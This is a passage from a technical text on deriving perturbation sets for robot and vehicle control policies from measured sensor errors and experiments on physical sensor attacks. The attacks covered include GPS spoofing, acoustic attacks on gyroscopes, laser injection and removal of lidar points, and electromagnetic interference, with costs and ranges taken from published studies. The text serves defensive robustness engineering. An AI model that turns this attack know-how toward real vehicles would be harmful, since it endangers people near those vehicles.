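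To measure g and σ_r, a tester points the fixed camera at an evenly lit card and takes two frames at each of several exposure times. Subtracting one frame from the other removes the effects of dust, uneven lighting and differences between pixels. Half the variance of the result is the noise variance. A plot of noise variance against average brightness is a straight line with slope g and intercept σ_r². The test needs the camera's raw output, since noise reduction, compression and contrast adjustment change the relationship between variance and brightness.

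On a moving robot, motion blur, glare and damaged frames can change pixels far more than photon noise does. Engineers have to record these errors while the robot is in use, because a still camera pointed at a flat card doesn't produce them.

### Comparing with a reference

For satellite positioning, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and software that estimates a robot's state, engineers usually measure error by subtracting a reference measurement from the output. The reference should be several times more accurate than the sensor and share its clock and coordinate system. Indoors, the reference is often motion capture, in which fixed cameras track markers on the robot. Schubert and colleagues used a system that is accurate to about 1 mm for a stationary object. To match its clock to the IMU's, they compared the rotation rates from the two systems and shifted one recording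 until they agreed best. They also found a constant lag of 5.3 ms between their cameras and IMU. On a robot moving at 20 m/s, an uncorrected lag of that size would add 11 cm of apparent error.

The reference for a satellite receiver can be a surveyed point or, for a moving receiver, a high-grade receiver combined with an IMU. Schubert and colleagues list one such combined reference, from the KITTI driving dataset, as accurate to within 10 cm. That is accurate enough to test a smartphone with errors of metres, but not a corrected receiver with errors of a few centimetres. When the receiver is stationary, errors caused by reflections from buildings change slowly as the satellites move, so successive readings have similar errors. An hour of fixes at one per second gives 3,600 readings, but perhaps only a few dozen independent ones, all from one place.

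For lidar, the tester can place flat targets at surveyed distances and vary the angle and the surface, including black, glossy and wet ones. For each combination, the tester needs to record both the error in the measured distance and the share of pulses that do not return. Missing pulses need their own measurement because a policy may receive one as the maximum distance, meaning "nothing there", and an average over successful pulses would leave out that error.

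Published figures for state estimators need some care too. A common measure is the absolute trajectory error:

r = min over T of √( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖T pᵢ − qᵢ‖² )

Here pᵢ is an estimated position, qᵢ is the reference position at the same time, and T is the rotation and shift that best align the two paths. This works for comparing the shapes of paths, but a policy receives pᵢ without the correction T. If every estimate were 1 m too far left, r would be zero, but the car in the first example would still leave its lane. For a robustness requirement, the engineer needs the uncorrected errors in the coordinates the policy uses.

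Schubert and colleagues tested four systems for visual-inertial odometry, which tracks motion by combining camera images with IMU readings. On handheld paths of 67 to 146 m around a room, the systems had trajectory errors of 2 to 33 cm. On outdoor walks of about 0.9 to 2.7 km, even the best system on each walk had an error of between 4 and 75 m. An odometry error figure is therefore of little use without the length and setting of the run.

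### How Swift learned from its own errors

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy on errors they had measured on the real drone. The drone, Swift, raced three human champions around a 75 m lap with seven gates, using only its onboard sensors. Its visual-inertial odometry drifted badly at racing speed, partly because the camera images blurred. To correct the position estimate, a neural network located the gate corners in each image, and a Kalman filter, which weights measurements by their expected errors, combined these detections with the odometry. The policy received the resulting estimates of position, velocity and orientation, the relative position of the next gate, and its own previous command.

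The team first trained the policy in simulation with exact observations, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then used it to fly the real drone, giving it positions from motion capture so that it flew well while the onboard odometry also estimated the drone's state. Over three flights, about 50 s in all, they recorded the estimated and true states at the same moments. The differences between the two gave nine series of errors, three each for position, velocity and orientation.

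To each series they fitted a Gaussian process, which treats the error as a random function of the drone's true state. Its kernel, κ, describes how closely the errors in two states are related:

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = σ_f² exp( −½ (zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ L⁻² (zᵢ − zⱼ) ) + σ_n²

The vectors zᵢ and zⱼ describe the two states, σ_f² sets the size of the smooth part of the error, and σ_n² is the noise variance. L holds a length scale for each feature of the state. For two nearly identical states, the exponential is close to 1, so their errors are similar. For states two length scales apart, it is 0.14. The team chose the values of σ_f, σ_n and L that make the recorded errors most probable.

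Each sample from the fitted process is a complete error curve that changes gradually as the drone moves around the track, whereas the standard ball lets the error jump at every step. Kaufmann and colleagues added such samples to the simulator's observations, corrected the simulated dynamics, and trained the policy for 20% more steps.

The team tested Swift's policy in simulation against three alternatives: a policy trained on exact observations, a policy trained with generic random changes to observations and dynamics, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All three alternatives completed the track with exact observations and simple dynamics. With the fitted observation errors, none of them completed a lap, while Swift's policy did with a slightly longer lap time. The second alternative's failure is the most interesting because that policy had also trained on disturbed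 observations, though not with the measured errors. The alternatives got farther round the track when the team gave them the same error model, but only Swift finished reliably.

The test errors came from the same fitted model that Swift had trained on, so the comparison is good evidence that training on the errors a policy will meet helps, but weaker evidence that 50 s of data had captured the real errors. Swift won 15 of 25 physical races. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent. It clearly coped with real perception errors on that track, but the races do not separate the effect of the error model from that of the corrected dynamics.

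The errors might also have changed once the drone flew on its own estimates, since a policy that takes a different path receives different images. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this by recording new errors from the fine-tuned policy and training again. The distance from the gate centres changed by about 9 cm and the lap time by 0.02 s, so one round was enough here. Both rounds used the same track, and the team warns that the system can fail if the surroundings look different from those in training, for instance in different light.

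### Racing drones since Swift

Later teams have mostly tried to do without motion capture, which few real sites have. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) used a conventional controller and focused on reducing the errors. They used the gates to correct drift in the odometry, smoothed the estimate with a second filter and predicted the drone's state forward to make up for delay. Before they added the smoothing, jumps in the estimate had caused instability and crashes. On a track with motion capture, their drone averaged 4.44 s per lap using the exact positions and 4.65 s using its own sensors. The difference of about 5% shows roughly how much the remaining error slowed the drone, though the second figure comes from only six laps.

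Bahnam and colleagues, whose drone won the 2025 Abu Dhabi competition, had no reference there, so they relied on the gates. They used the drone's estimated position and a map of the track to calculate where each gate should appear in the camera image, then compared this with where it did appear. This let them correct the angle of the camera, whose flexible mount shifted after crashes. An error of 2° in that angle misplaces a gate 5 m away by 17 cm, and it persists until corrected. In simulation, the method reduced errors of up to 2° to less than 1° on average. It can't detect errors in the map itself.

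The drone's policy was trained with large random changes to the drone's dynamics but assumed a perfect state estimate. Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately model the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes.

In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) worked with errors in images rather than positions. Their policy receives a black-and-white mask that marks the gates, and real masks are more ragged than the clean simulated ones. They trained a network to make simulated masks look real, using about 4,000 real and simulated images that did not have to show the same scenes. Real masks were also often too thin for a while at a time, so Verraest and colleagues thinned the training masks half the time and kept each setting for 100 steps on average, or about a second. They left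 out the accelerometer because it tended to saturate. The resulting policy flew a real drone at up to 21 m/s.

Flying a real drone does not always test real sensor error. *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) used a real drone, but a computer generated its camera images during the flight. Such a flight tests the policy with real motors and air, but not with a real camera's errors.

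### Why the error depends on the state

A bench test gives one noise figure for a gyroscope. A learned perception module has no such single figure, because its error depends on the image, and the image depends on where the robot is, where it is looking and how fast it is moving. Bahnam and colleagues built this into their Kalman filter, which assumes a position variance of

σ² = 0.02 d² / (N_c² N_g)

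where d is the distance to the gate in metres, N_c the number of corners found and N_g the number of gates. With four corners of one gate at 4 m, the assumed error is 14 cm. At 8 m it doubles to 28 cm. With eight corners of two gates at 4 m, it falls to 5 cm. (These are settings of the filter, not measured errors.) A perturbation set of one fixed size would be too large for some of these positions and too small for others. Turning such data into limits is the subject of a later section.

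The policy's actions also affect the errors in its observations. A drone that turns away from the next gate to make a tighter turn loses sight of the gate corners it would have used to correct its position estimate. Swift's simulated tests left out this effect because the sampled errors did not depend on whether the policy kept the gate in view.

The MonoRace drone's sensor errors were worst during the most demanding parts of a flight. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, mostly in a steep dive between two gates, and its readings became erratic. This caused two of the first four flights with the second-fastest policy to crash. After the team replaced the saturated readings with predictions from a model of the drone, all three remaining flights succeeded. The camera cable also bent under high thrust and picked up interference, which damaged between 8%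 and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. An average over a whole flight would understate such errors because it includes the calmer stretches.

### Why good logs understate the worst errors

Engineers tend to record data in good light with working equipment, and to analyse the runs that finished. Bahnam and colleagues, for example, calculated the accuracy of their vision system from their three fastest successful flights. This was reasonable for comparing image-processing methods, but it excludes any error that caused a crash. Even in the fastest successful flight, only 963 of 1,620 frames showed enough gate corners to calculate a position, so a table of position errors would omit the other 41%.

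Rare errors need many runs. If a fault occurs in one run out of 100, three flights have a 97% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More readings per second do not help, because they repeat the same conditions. Where 300 runs are impractical, the engineer can produce the bad conditions on purpose, by flying at dusk, warming the IMU, covering part of the lens or unplugging a cable. These trials show how large the errors can get, although not how often they occur in service. (Deliberate interference by an attacker needs separate tests, which the next section describes.)

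Cleaning the data can distort the measurement in the same way as selective recording. Faulty values in the reference should be removed, as Schubert and colleagues did with their motion capture data, but outliers and gaps in the sensor's own log should stay and be labeled, because the policy will receive them too.

### What to hold out

Some of the data has to be kept out of the fitting to check whether the error model describes new errors. Splitting the readings at random does not test this, because at 200 readings per second, each held-out reading has neighbours 5 ms away in the fitting data, and a drifting bias is practically the same in all of them. The check would pass even if the drift were different the next day.

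The split should therefore keep each run whole, and preferably each day, place and individual sensor too. Two IMUs of the same model can have different biases, so a requirement for a fleet needs data from units not used in the fitting. It helps to divide the runs into three groups: one to fit the error model, one to set the limits, and one that nobody examines until the limits are final. The last group should include the hardest conditions in which the robot is meant to work, as well as runs in which the finished policy controls the robot from its own sensor readings, because an earlier policy may have visited different states.

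An error model for a learned detector needs data from flights that the detector has never seen, because a detector usually does better on images it has trained on. Bosello and colleagues, for example, adapted their gate detector to one track with 3,412 images from flights there, so its errors on those flights would look too small.

If the final group contains errors to which the model assigns almost no probability, the engineer should find out what caused them, extend the data and refit the model. The next check needs new runs because the old ones have already influenced the model.

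## Establishing what an attacker can do to the sensors

Logs of ordinary operation rarely contain attacks, so they can't establish a limit on the errors an attacker could cause. Finding that limit requires experiments on the sensors. These experiments produce a list of the attacker's capabilities, which replaces the single radius ε. The list specifies the channel, size, timing and knowledge in the threat model, along with how precisely and from what distance the attacker can act.

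An early example of such a list comes from Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They attacked the part of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, that finds obstacles in lidar scans. A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each marking where a laser pulse hit something. The team first measured which false points a laser aimed at the sensor could produce, and then searched for a damaging attack among those alone. Written as a perturbation set, their approach is

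B(s) = { s ⊕ t : t in A }

Here, s is the true scan, t is a cloud of false points, ⊕ merges the two, and A contains every false cloud that the equipment can produce. In this case, A held clouds of up to 60 points within an arc of 8°, which the attacker could move nearer or farther, up or down, and sideways. The attacker could make a false point appear on empty road 5 m ahead of the car without changing the rest of the scan.

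### Changing the data and changing the signal

Someone who controls the software between the sensors and the policy can set any reading to any value at every step, from anywhere with a network connection, until somebody removes them. They may also be able to copy the policy and plan the attack against it. A small perturbation ball is a poor model of this attacker, because only a desire to avoid detection keeps their changes small. Training the policy to tolerate false readings is a weak defence, since an attacker with this much access can often overwrite the policy's commands too. Authentication and encryption suit the problem better. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) leaves such attackers out of its study of drones and other robotic vehicles because the vehicles can authenticate and encrypt their messages.

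An attacker who can only send signals at a sensor has much less freedom. The signal has to reach the sensor and resemble one it accepts, and the effect usually ends when the vehicle moves out of range. Aim and timing limit the attack's precision, but the error in the affected channel can still be enormous, as in the earlier GPS example.

Such an attacker may know a lot about the sensor and nothing about the policy. Papers use the term "white-box" for both kinds of knowledge. Cao and colleagues use it for full access to the learned model, while Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, use it for attacks that require predicting when a lidar fires its laser. A threat model should state the two kinds of knowledge separately, because anyone can buy the same lidar and study it, while the policy may be secret.

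### Satellite positioning

Signals from navigation satellites are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and most receivers do not check who sent them. A nearby transmitter can therefore drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 71 papers on sensor spoofing, cites a demonstration against vehicle navigation that used a pen-sized device costing $223, and gives 40 m as an example attack distance.

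Jamming causes missing satellite positions, while spoofing adds an offset that can jump or grow slowly. A slowly growing offset is harder to detect. For example, ArduPilot, a widely used open-source program for controlling drones, stops using satellite positions when they differ too much from the motion measured by the inertial sensors, so a sudden jump of 50 m should trigger the check while a gradual shift may not. The attacks that Xu and colleagues describe include one that shifts the position slightly and continuously, so that the false route still matches real roads, and one that pushes a vehicle off the road or into the oncoming lane.

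Whether a spoofing attack works depends as much on the drone's receiver and software as on the attacker's transmitter. Kim and colleagues' first attempt to spoof a drone's position, from less than a metre away, had no effect. They had imitated only GPS, but the receiver also used other countries' satellites, and the inertial sensors still measured the drone's velocity correctly. The attack worked after they installed a GPS-only receiver and changed the software's settings to give more weight to satellite data and less to inertial data.

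Kim and colleagues report that reflections from buildings can shift a measured position by more than 15 m, even without an attacker. Jamming was the only attack in their study that they found drone developers discussing on public forums. A policy for city streets therefore needs to cope with large position errors and lost signals, even if its designers don't expect spoofing.

### Sound on gyroscopes

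The small gyroscopes and accelerometers in drones each contain a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass resonate, so the sensor reports motion that isn't there. The typical error is a fast oscillation, although some attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues add a bias to an accelerometer's output or even control it.

The errors are much larger than those in standard tests. Gyroscopes in the experiments by Kim and colleagues were wrong by up to about 600° per second, compared with 8.6° per second in the earlier Hopper example. This error is in the raw reading, though, and filtering may remove almost all of it before the policy receives its estimates. In one comparison, ArduPilot's filters removed the false motion even with every inertial sensor under attack. PX4, another popular drone program, let through enough false motion to crash the drone with only one sensor affected.

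Redundant sensors also help against acoustic attacks, because each sensor model resonates at its own pitch and several tones played together interfere with one another. A drone with one or two of its three gyroscopes affected tilted by about 20°, then recovered when the software switched to an intact one. Only 2.4% of the real flight logs that Kim and colleagues collected came from vehicles with a single inertial unit.

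The attack's range is harder to establish. Xu and colleagues cite a range of up to about 38 m with a loudspeaker loud enough for people nearby to notice. Kim and colleagues placed their speaker about 15 cm from the circuit board and removed the board's shielding, so their test shows the effect of sound that reaches the sensor but gives little evidence of how far away an attacker can stand.

### Lasers on lidar

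A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so an extra pulse of the right kind creates a false point. Light travels 15 cm out and back in one nanosecond. An attacker who wants to place a false point within 15 cm of a chosen position must therefore time the pulse to within a nanosecond.

In 2019, Cao and colleagues could produce about 100 false lidar points, about 60 of them reliably, compared with about 10 in previous work. They tried adding the points to a scan in 100 directions around the car and in 100 random shapes, but Apollo never detected an obstacle. Searching for shapes that exploited the detector's weaknesses succeeded about 30% of the time, and a better search raised this to about 75%. In simulation, a false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car stuck at a junction. The attack required full knowledge of the detector. The team also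 recorded the false points indoors and merged them with road data on a computer, so they did not show that anyone could hit a moving car's lidar.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number of points an attacker could fake to about 200, according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, though a later benchmark lists 140. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then improved the equipment and tested it on the Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar that most earlier studies had used. They replaced nearly every point in an arc of about 83°, more than 6,000 in total. The fake points were off by about 10 cm within a scan and 35 cm from one scan to the next. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15°, so an attacker could now copy all of a car's points without needing to know the detector's weaknesses.

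The same study showed how much depends on the lidar. The team tested object injection on seven models:

| Lidar (year) | Feature that hinders the attacker | False points | Chosen shape possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c (2017) | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| OS1-32 (2019) | Random timing | 28 | No |
| Realsense L515 (2019) | Random timing | 321 | No |
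| Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | No |
| Helios 5515 (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | No |

Manufacturers added random pulse timing and pulse fingerprints to stop lidars from interfering with one another. A fingerprint lets the lidar identify its own light. Random timing prevents the attacker from predicting the next pulse, so the false points land at random distances. The Horizon's 19,182 points are therefore noise and not a false car, and a requirement based only on the number of points would rank these sensors misleadingly.

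Random points can still hide objects. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues also fired pulses at a higher rate than the lidar did, which scattered the true points and could remove more than 5,000 of them from a 10 by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars. The attacker did not need to know the lidar's timing. Against a lidar with pulse fingerprints, only about 2% of the attempts succeeded.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) soon overcame that protection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, removing more than 96% of the points in a sector 20° wide and 16° high on three lidars with fingerprints. They also attacked a car from 110 m away as it travelled at 60 km/h, whereas earlier experiments had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 m. Their older removal method succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, and their newer one succeeded every time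 until it was 40 m away. At 60 km/h, a car takes about 5.4 s to go from 110 m to 20 m. A 20° sector is about 7 m wide at 20 m, more than enough to cover a car.

The parts cost about $2,300, not counting laboratory instruments and a laptop. The road was straight and flat, and the team knew the height of the lidar. They also tested a vehicle controlled by driving software, which failed to detect an SUV-sized object. According to the project's website, that removal test ran at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The high-speed result shows that an attacker can keep the laser on target, and the slow one shows that the false data can change what the vehicle does, but the team did not test both together at 60 km/h.

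*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) turned such measurements into a benchmark whose settings describe what an attacker does rather than a radius. Its removal attack deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide, with the percentage depending on the width. This attack sometimes fails to fire, with a probability that depends on the distance to the target. The injection attack adds 100 to 1,000 points in the shape of a car. Both attacks run for 3.2 s, pause for 3.2 s and start again.

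In tests of nine object detectors, those with better scores on ordinary data tended to resist removal better but to accept false cars more readily. The likely cause is the common practice of pasting recorded cars into other scenes to get more training examples, which teaches the detector to accept a car-shaped cluster almost anywhere. A single robustness score would hide this trade-off. The benchmark's injection tests probably overstate what an attacker can do to many newer lidars, because they assume control over the injected shape, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues achieved only on the VLP-16.

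Lasers can also mislead a vehicle about its own position if it estimates that position by matching each scan to the previous one or to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long route. In places with many distinctive surfaces, such as city streets, the matching had withstood false points until *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used a false wall that moves. The wall must not move too far between scans, or the software discards it as an outlier. The resulting position error builds up, much like the slow offset from satellite spoofing, and a policy that receives only a position estimate could not distinguish the two.

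### Electromagnetic interference

A strong magnetic field near a drone's compass makes the heading wrong. Kim and colleagues' magnet worked only within 30 cm. The current version of ArduPilot limited the effect to roll-rate errors of about 2° per second, but a drone running a much older version crashed.

Interference with the wiring inside a vehicle is more serious because it can corrupt every sensor that sends data over the same wires. It is one of the few physical attacks that can cause errors in every reading at once, as the standard ball allows, but the false values are mostly garbage that the attacker did not choose. Kim and colleagues had no equipment for this attack, so they estimated the size of the errors from another team's video and injected similar errors in simulation. Their results for this attack are therefore less certain than their other results.

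Radio waves can also create false lidar points. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports more than 16,000 of them, most of which formed a wall around the sensor. With finer control of the signal, the points took the shape of a pedestrian. An engineer who has ruled out laser attacks on a particular lidar still has to consider radio attacks.

### Light and objects in front of cameras

Anyone can change what a camera sees by changing the scene. Xu and colleagues list stickers on traffic signs, images projected onto a road or wall, and infrared light that cameras detect but people do not. A sticker costs less than $100 and keeps working after the attacker has left. These attacks usually produce a false object, a missing one or a false lane marking. They change some pixels completely and leave the rest alone, whereas the Atari tests made tiny changes to every pixel. A sticker also stays in place, so its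 image grows and shifts as the car approaches, but its pattern can't change from one frame to the next.

Some drones have a downward-facing camera that estimates their motion from the ground moving past. An attacker can project moving images onto the ground to create a false sideways velocity estimate, and the drone drifts as it corrects for it. Few drones are exposed to this attack, since only about 10% of the configurations in the logs used such a camera.

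### From the sensor to the policy

Most policies receive processed data, and the processing can carry an error from one sensor to another. Xu and colleagues trace seven routes from a false signal to a wrong action. In one, false motion readings make a camera's image stabiliser blur the picture, and the vehicle then misidentifies an object. In another, a false satellite position spoils the correction that the software applies to lidar scans, which can hide objects although nobody has touched the lidar. If the perturbation set changes only the reading under attack, it leaves out these effects. (The survey excludes systems in which one learned model turns raw sensor data directly into commands, so the routes for those may differ.)

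Safety features can add their own errors. When Kim and colleagues attacked all of a simulated drone's inertial sensors with sound, ArduPilot treated the disturbance as mechanical vibration and switched to a less accurate method of estimating the drone's motion. The drone crashed after about 90 s. With that feature turned off, the drone stayed stable for about 50 s longer. Another safety feature, which hands control to a human pilot, would have kept the drone fairly stable but did not trigger.

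Testers can capture such effects by adding the error at the sensor and running the vehicle's real software between the sensor and the policy. The resulting observations belong in the perturbation set. Adding the error directly to the policy's input would miss both the filter that removes most of an oscillation and the safety feature that makes matters worse.

### How many vehicles meet the conditions

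Kim and colleagues studied six kinds of attack, each at two levels. The "demonstrated" level covers what earlier researchers had done in experiments, such as disturbing one inertial sensor. The "worst-case" level assumes that the attacker has overcome the known obstacles and can, for example, disturb every inertial sensor. At first, the team could reproduce only six of these 12 attacks.

They then built a program that flies the same simulated mission with and without the attack, and counts the attack as successful only if it causes a failure that does not occur in the undisturbed flight. The program varies the type of vehicle, its sensors, its software and version, the flight mode, the settings and the surroundings. Once the team knew which conditions each attack needed, 11 of the 12 worked. They checked the simulations with 33 physical attacks, which gave consistent results. They also looked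 for the same conditions in 30,059 logs from real users.

The best-known result is that an average of 57% of users were vulnerable. The figures for crashes are more useful for a safety requirement, and they vary widely:

| Attack | ArduPilot, demonstrated | ArduPilot, worst case | PX4, demonstrated | PX4, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | 0% | 58% | 0% | 61% |
| Satellite jamming | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
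| Sound on inertial sensors | 0% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Magnetic field on compass | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Interference with wiring | 64% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Images on the ground | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

For an attacker who knows nothing about the vehicle, the conditions for a crash held in 21% of the ArduPilot logs and 25.5% of the PX4 logs, averaged over the 12 attacks. If the attacker knows the configuration and picks the best attack for it, the shares rise to 75% and 77%. Knowing the vehicle's configuration therefore roughly triples the risk, even if the attacker learns nothing about a policy.

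These percentages may not be typical, because the ArduPilot figures rest on only 101 logs and the PX4 logs came from users who had uploaded them for analysis. Many of the vehicles also avoided the attacks because a person was flying them in a manual mode that ignores the affected sensors. A learned policy does not have that protection. For sound attacks on PX4, 98.7% of the logs showed a suitable vehicle and sensors, while 61% met every condition. The 98.7% figure is probably closer to the exposure of a fleet that always flies itself.

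### Are physical attacks too hard to plan for?

The drone developers whom Kim and colleagues contacted mostly expected newer circuit boards and well-tuned filters to stop the attacks, and they considered the rest a problem for hardware designers. The evidence partly supports them. Half the attacks failed on the first attempt, several never caused a crash, and some worked only when the attacker was close enough to strike the drone by hand. Random timing in lidars has also made it much harder to create false cars with a laser.

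However, attacks on sensors have improved quickly, and the difficulty of an attack in one year has been a poor guide to its difficulty in the next. In roughly four years, the number of false lidar points that researchers could create with lasers rose from about 60 to over 6,000. The speed of the targets they attacked rose from 5 to 60 km/h. Pulse fingerprinting, a defense that stopped nearly all removal attempts in one study, stopped very few in the next. Each of these changes took less time than a vehicle can stay in service.

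Defences are improving too. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) recovered 92% of the vehicles that an attack had hidden from a stationary lidar and 73% of those hidden from a moving one. The method needs the full record of the returning light, which most lidars discard. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that uses ordinary equipment. It compares the lidar's position estimate with data from the inertial sensors and detects the false position with over 90% accuracy. Such defences may justify a smaller perturbation set, but only for vehicles that have them, and only after someone has tested the defence by attacking it.

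An attack that seems too hard to carry out can therefore reasonably get a lower priority, but its difficulty is a weak reason to leave it out of a requirement that has to hold for ten years. The two levels that Kim and colleagues used offer a practical compromise. The policy has to withstand demonstrated attacks that fit the vehicle's sensors and surroundings. For worst-case attacks, it may be enough that the vehicle stops safely.

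For a car with a recent lidar, an entry at the demonstrated level might specify a roadside attacker who removes at least 96% of the points in a sector 20° wide and 16° high, centred on one vehicle, from when the car is 110 m away until it is 40 m away. The attacker knows the lidar model but not the policy. The worst-case entry could widen the sector to 60° and continue the attack until the car has passed. Both entries need a date, the lidar model and the software version, because a change in any of them can make the entry wrong. The perturbation set also needs a mathematical limit on how fast each error can change from one step to the next.

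## Choosing the norm, the radius and the limits over time

A test needs a set B(s) from which an adversary can choose. To build it from the errors found in sensor logs and attack experiments, an engineer scales each sensor's error, chooses a shape for the set, decides what share of real disturbances it should contain, sets the radius to match, and limits how the error can change over time. Recorded data can determine most of these choices for noise and faults, but the limits for attacks come from experiments like those in the previous section.

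### Scaling each sensor by its own error

The standard tests divide each reading by its own standard deviation, which depends on how much the robot moves. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sensor's error, σᵢ, gives a set that depends on the sensors instead:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ r σᵢ for every reading i }

The radius r now has no units, and r = 3 allows each sensor up to three times its typical error. For the identical hip and knee sensors in the earlier example, the set allows the same error in degrees at both joints. If the policy expects normalised readings, a limit of 1° becomes 0.17 at the hip and 0.035 at the knee, so the training code has to accept a separate limit for each reading.

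The engineer should subtract any known bias first. Otherwise a set centred on the true state has to be wide enough to include the bias, so it also includes equally large errors in the opposite direction, which do not occur.

For a learned perception module, σᵢ can vary with the state. The MonoRace drone's filter, for instance, used an assumed position error of 14 cm at 4 m from a gate and 28 cm at 8 m. With those values and r = 3, the set would allow errors of up to 42 cm at 4 m and 84 cm at 8 m.

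### The shape of the set

| Shape | False observations it contains | Disturbances it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Every reading within its own limit | Rounding and other errors with a hard limit per sensor |
| Ellipsoid | Combinations of errors that are plausible together | Noise, especially in related readings |
| Sparse set | At most k readings wrong, by any amount | Dropouts, outliers and single failed sensors |
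| Image transformation | The true image after a limited shift, blur or change of brightness | Camera movement, focus and lighting |
| Union of sets | Anything in at least one of several sets | Separate causes that affect different sensors |

Boxes and ellipsoids are popular partly because they are easy to compute with. *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes the choice of set as a balance between generality and keeping the worst-case problem tractable. A slightly wrong shape that a tester can search thoroughly may be more useful than an exact one they can only sample.

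That argument fails for dropouts. A box that contains a lost reading has to be as wide as the sensor's full range, and if any of 17 sensors can fail, it has to be that wide for all of them, which lets the adversary falsify all 17 readings at once. A sparse set with k = 1 includes the same failures but allows only one at a time.

An image transformation also reduces the adversary's choices to what the cause can do. Shaking a camera by up to three pixels may change thousands of pixel values, but two numbers describe the shift, one for each direction. The adversary searches over those two numbers, and the result is always an image that a shaken camera could produce. (Diffusion models can generate more complicated changes, such as different weather, which a later section covers.)

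For lidar, *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) represents the disturbance as a small three-dimensional shift of each point on an object. This suits attacks that alter an object's surface, but not the laser attacks described in the previous section, which add or remove points. The disturbance set for those attacks has to contain scans with different numbers of points.

A car exposed to both GPS spoofing and lidar attacks needs a union of perturbation sets. One set might allow a position offset of up to 20 m with every other sensor inside its ordinary noise limits, and another might remove a sector of the lidar scan while the position stays nearly correct. The union leaves out simultaneous attacks, which matches what Guesmi and Shafique describe as the core assumption of combining cameras with lidar, that at least one sensor is reliable under most conditions. If the threat model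 includes an attacker with both devices, that assumption no longer helps, and the union has to include both errors together.

The adversary should usually choose one member of the union per run. If it can choose again at every step, it can spoof the GPS and then the lidar a tenth of a second later, which a roadside attacker with one device could not do.

### What 99% coverage means over a whole run

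Coverage is the share of real disturbances that stay inside the set. It can be measured over single readings, whole observations or whole runs, and the choice makes a large difference. An example is a robot with 17 readings, as Walker2d has, that runs for 1,000 steps with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each reading.

A band of ±2.58σ contains 99% of the errors in one reading. A run with 17 readings at each of 1,000 steps has 17,000 errors, so about 170 of them fall outside the band, spread over roughly 157 steps. A requirement that covers 99% of the errors in each reading therefore leaves out part of almost every run.

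To contain 95% of whole runs, the chance p that a single error falls outside must satisfy

(1 − p)^17,000 = 0.95

which gives p ≈ 0.000003, or one error in about 330,000. For Gaussian noise, this corresponds to a band of ±4.67σ. It is less than twice as wide as the 99% band, which seems a modest price for covering whole runs.

The box overstates the noise more in 17 dimensions. Its corner, where every reading errs by 4.67σ, is a Euclidean distance of 4.67 × √17 ≈ 19σ from the true state, while the noise vector typically has a length of about √17 ≈ 4σ. The chance that all 17 readings err by more than even 2σ in the same step is about 1 in 10²³, yet an adversary can use the corner at every step.

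An ellipsoid removes the corners. Here all the readings have the same noise, so the ellipsoid is an ordinary ball, and a radius of 7.0σ contains 95% of runs. Its volume is almost 900 times smaller than the box's, but it isn't smaller in every direction:

| Largest error allowed | Box | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| In one reading | 4.7σ | 7.0σ |
| In straight-line length | 19σ | 7.0σ |
| In the sum of all 17 readings | 79σ | 29σ |

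The last row matters for a policy that combines many readings, since errors that push the action the same way add up. In 95% of runs, real noise keeps the error in that sum within about 17σ, so the box overstates it by a factor of almost five and the ball by less than two. For a policy that relies mainly on one reading, the box is the tighter set. An engineer who is unsure can use the intersection, which allows only errors that are inside both. Two sets that each contain 95% of runs have an intersection that contains at least 90%, so keeping 95% requires slightly larger limits. (The next section describes training methods that tie the adversary to a noise distribution, another way to avoid the corners.)

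Correlation between readings changes the ellipsoid's shape. With a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each error and how each pair varies together, the size of an error vector e is its Mahalanobis distance:

d(e) = √( eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e )

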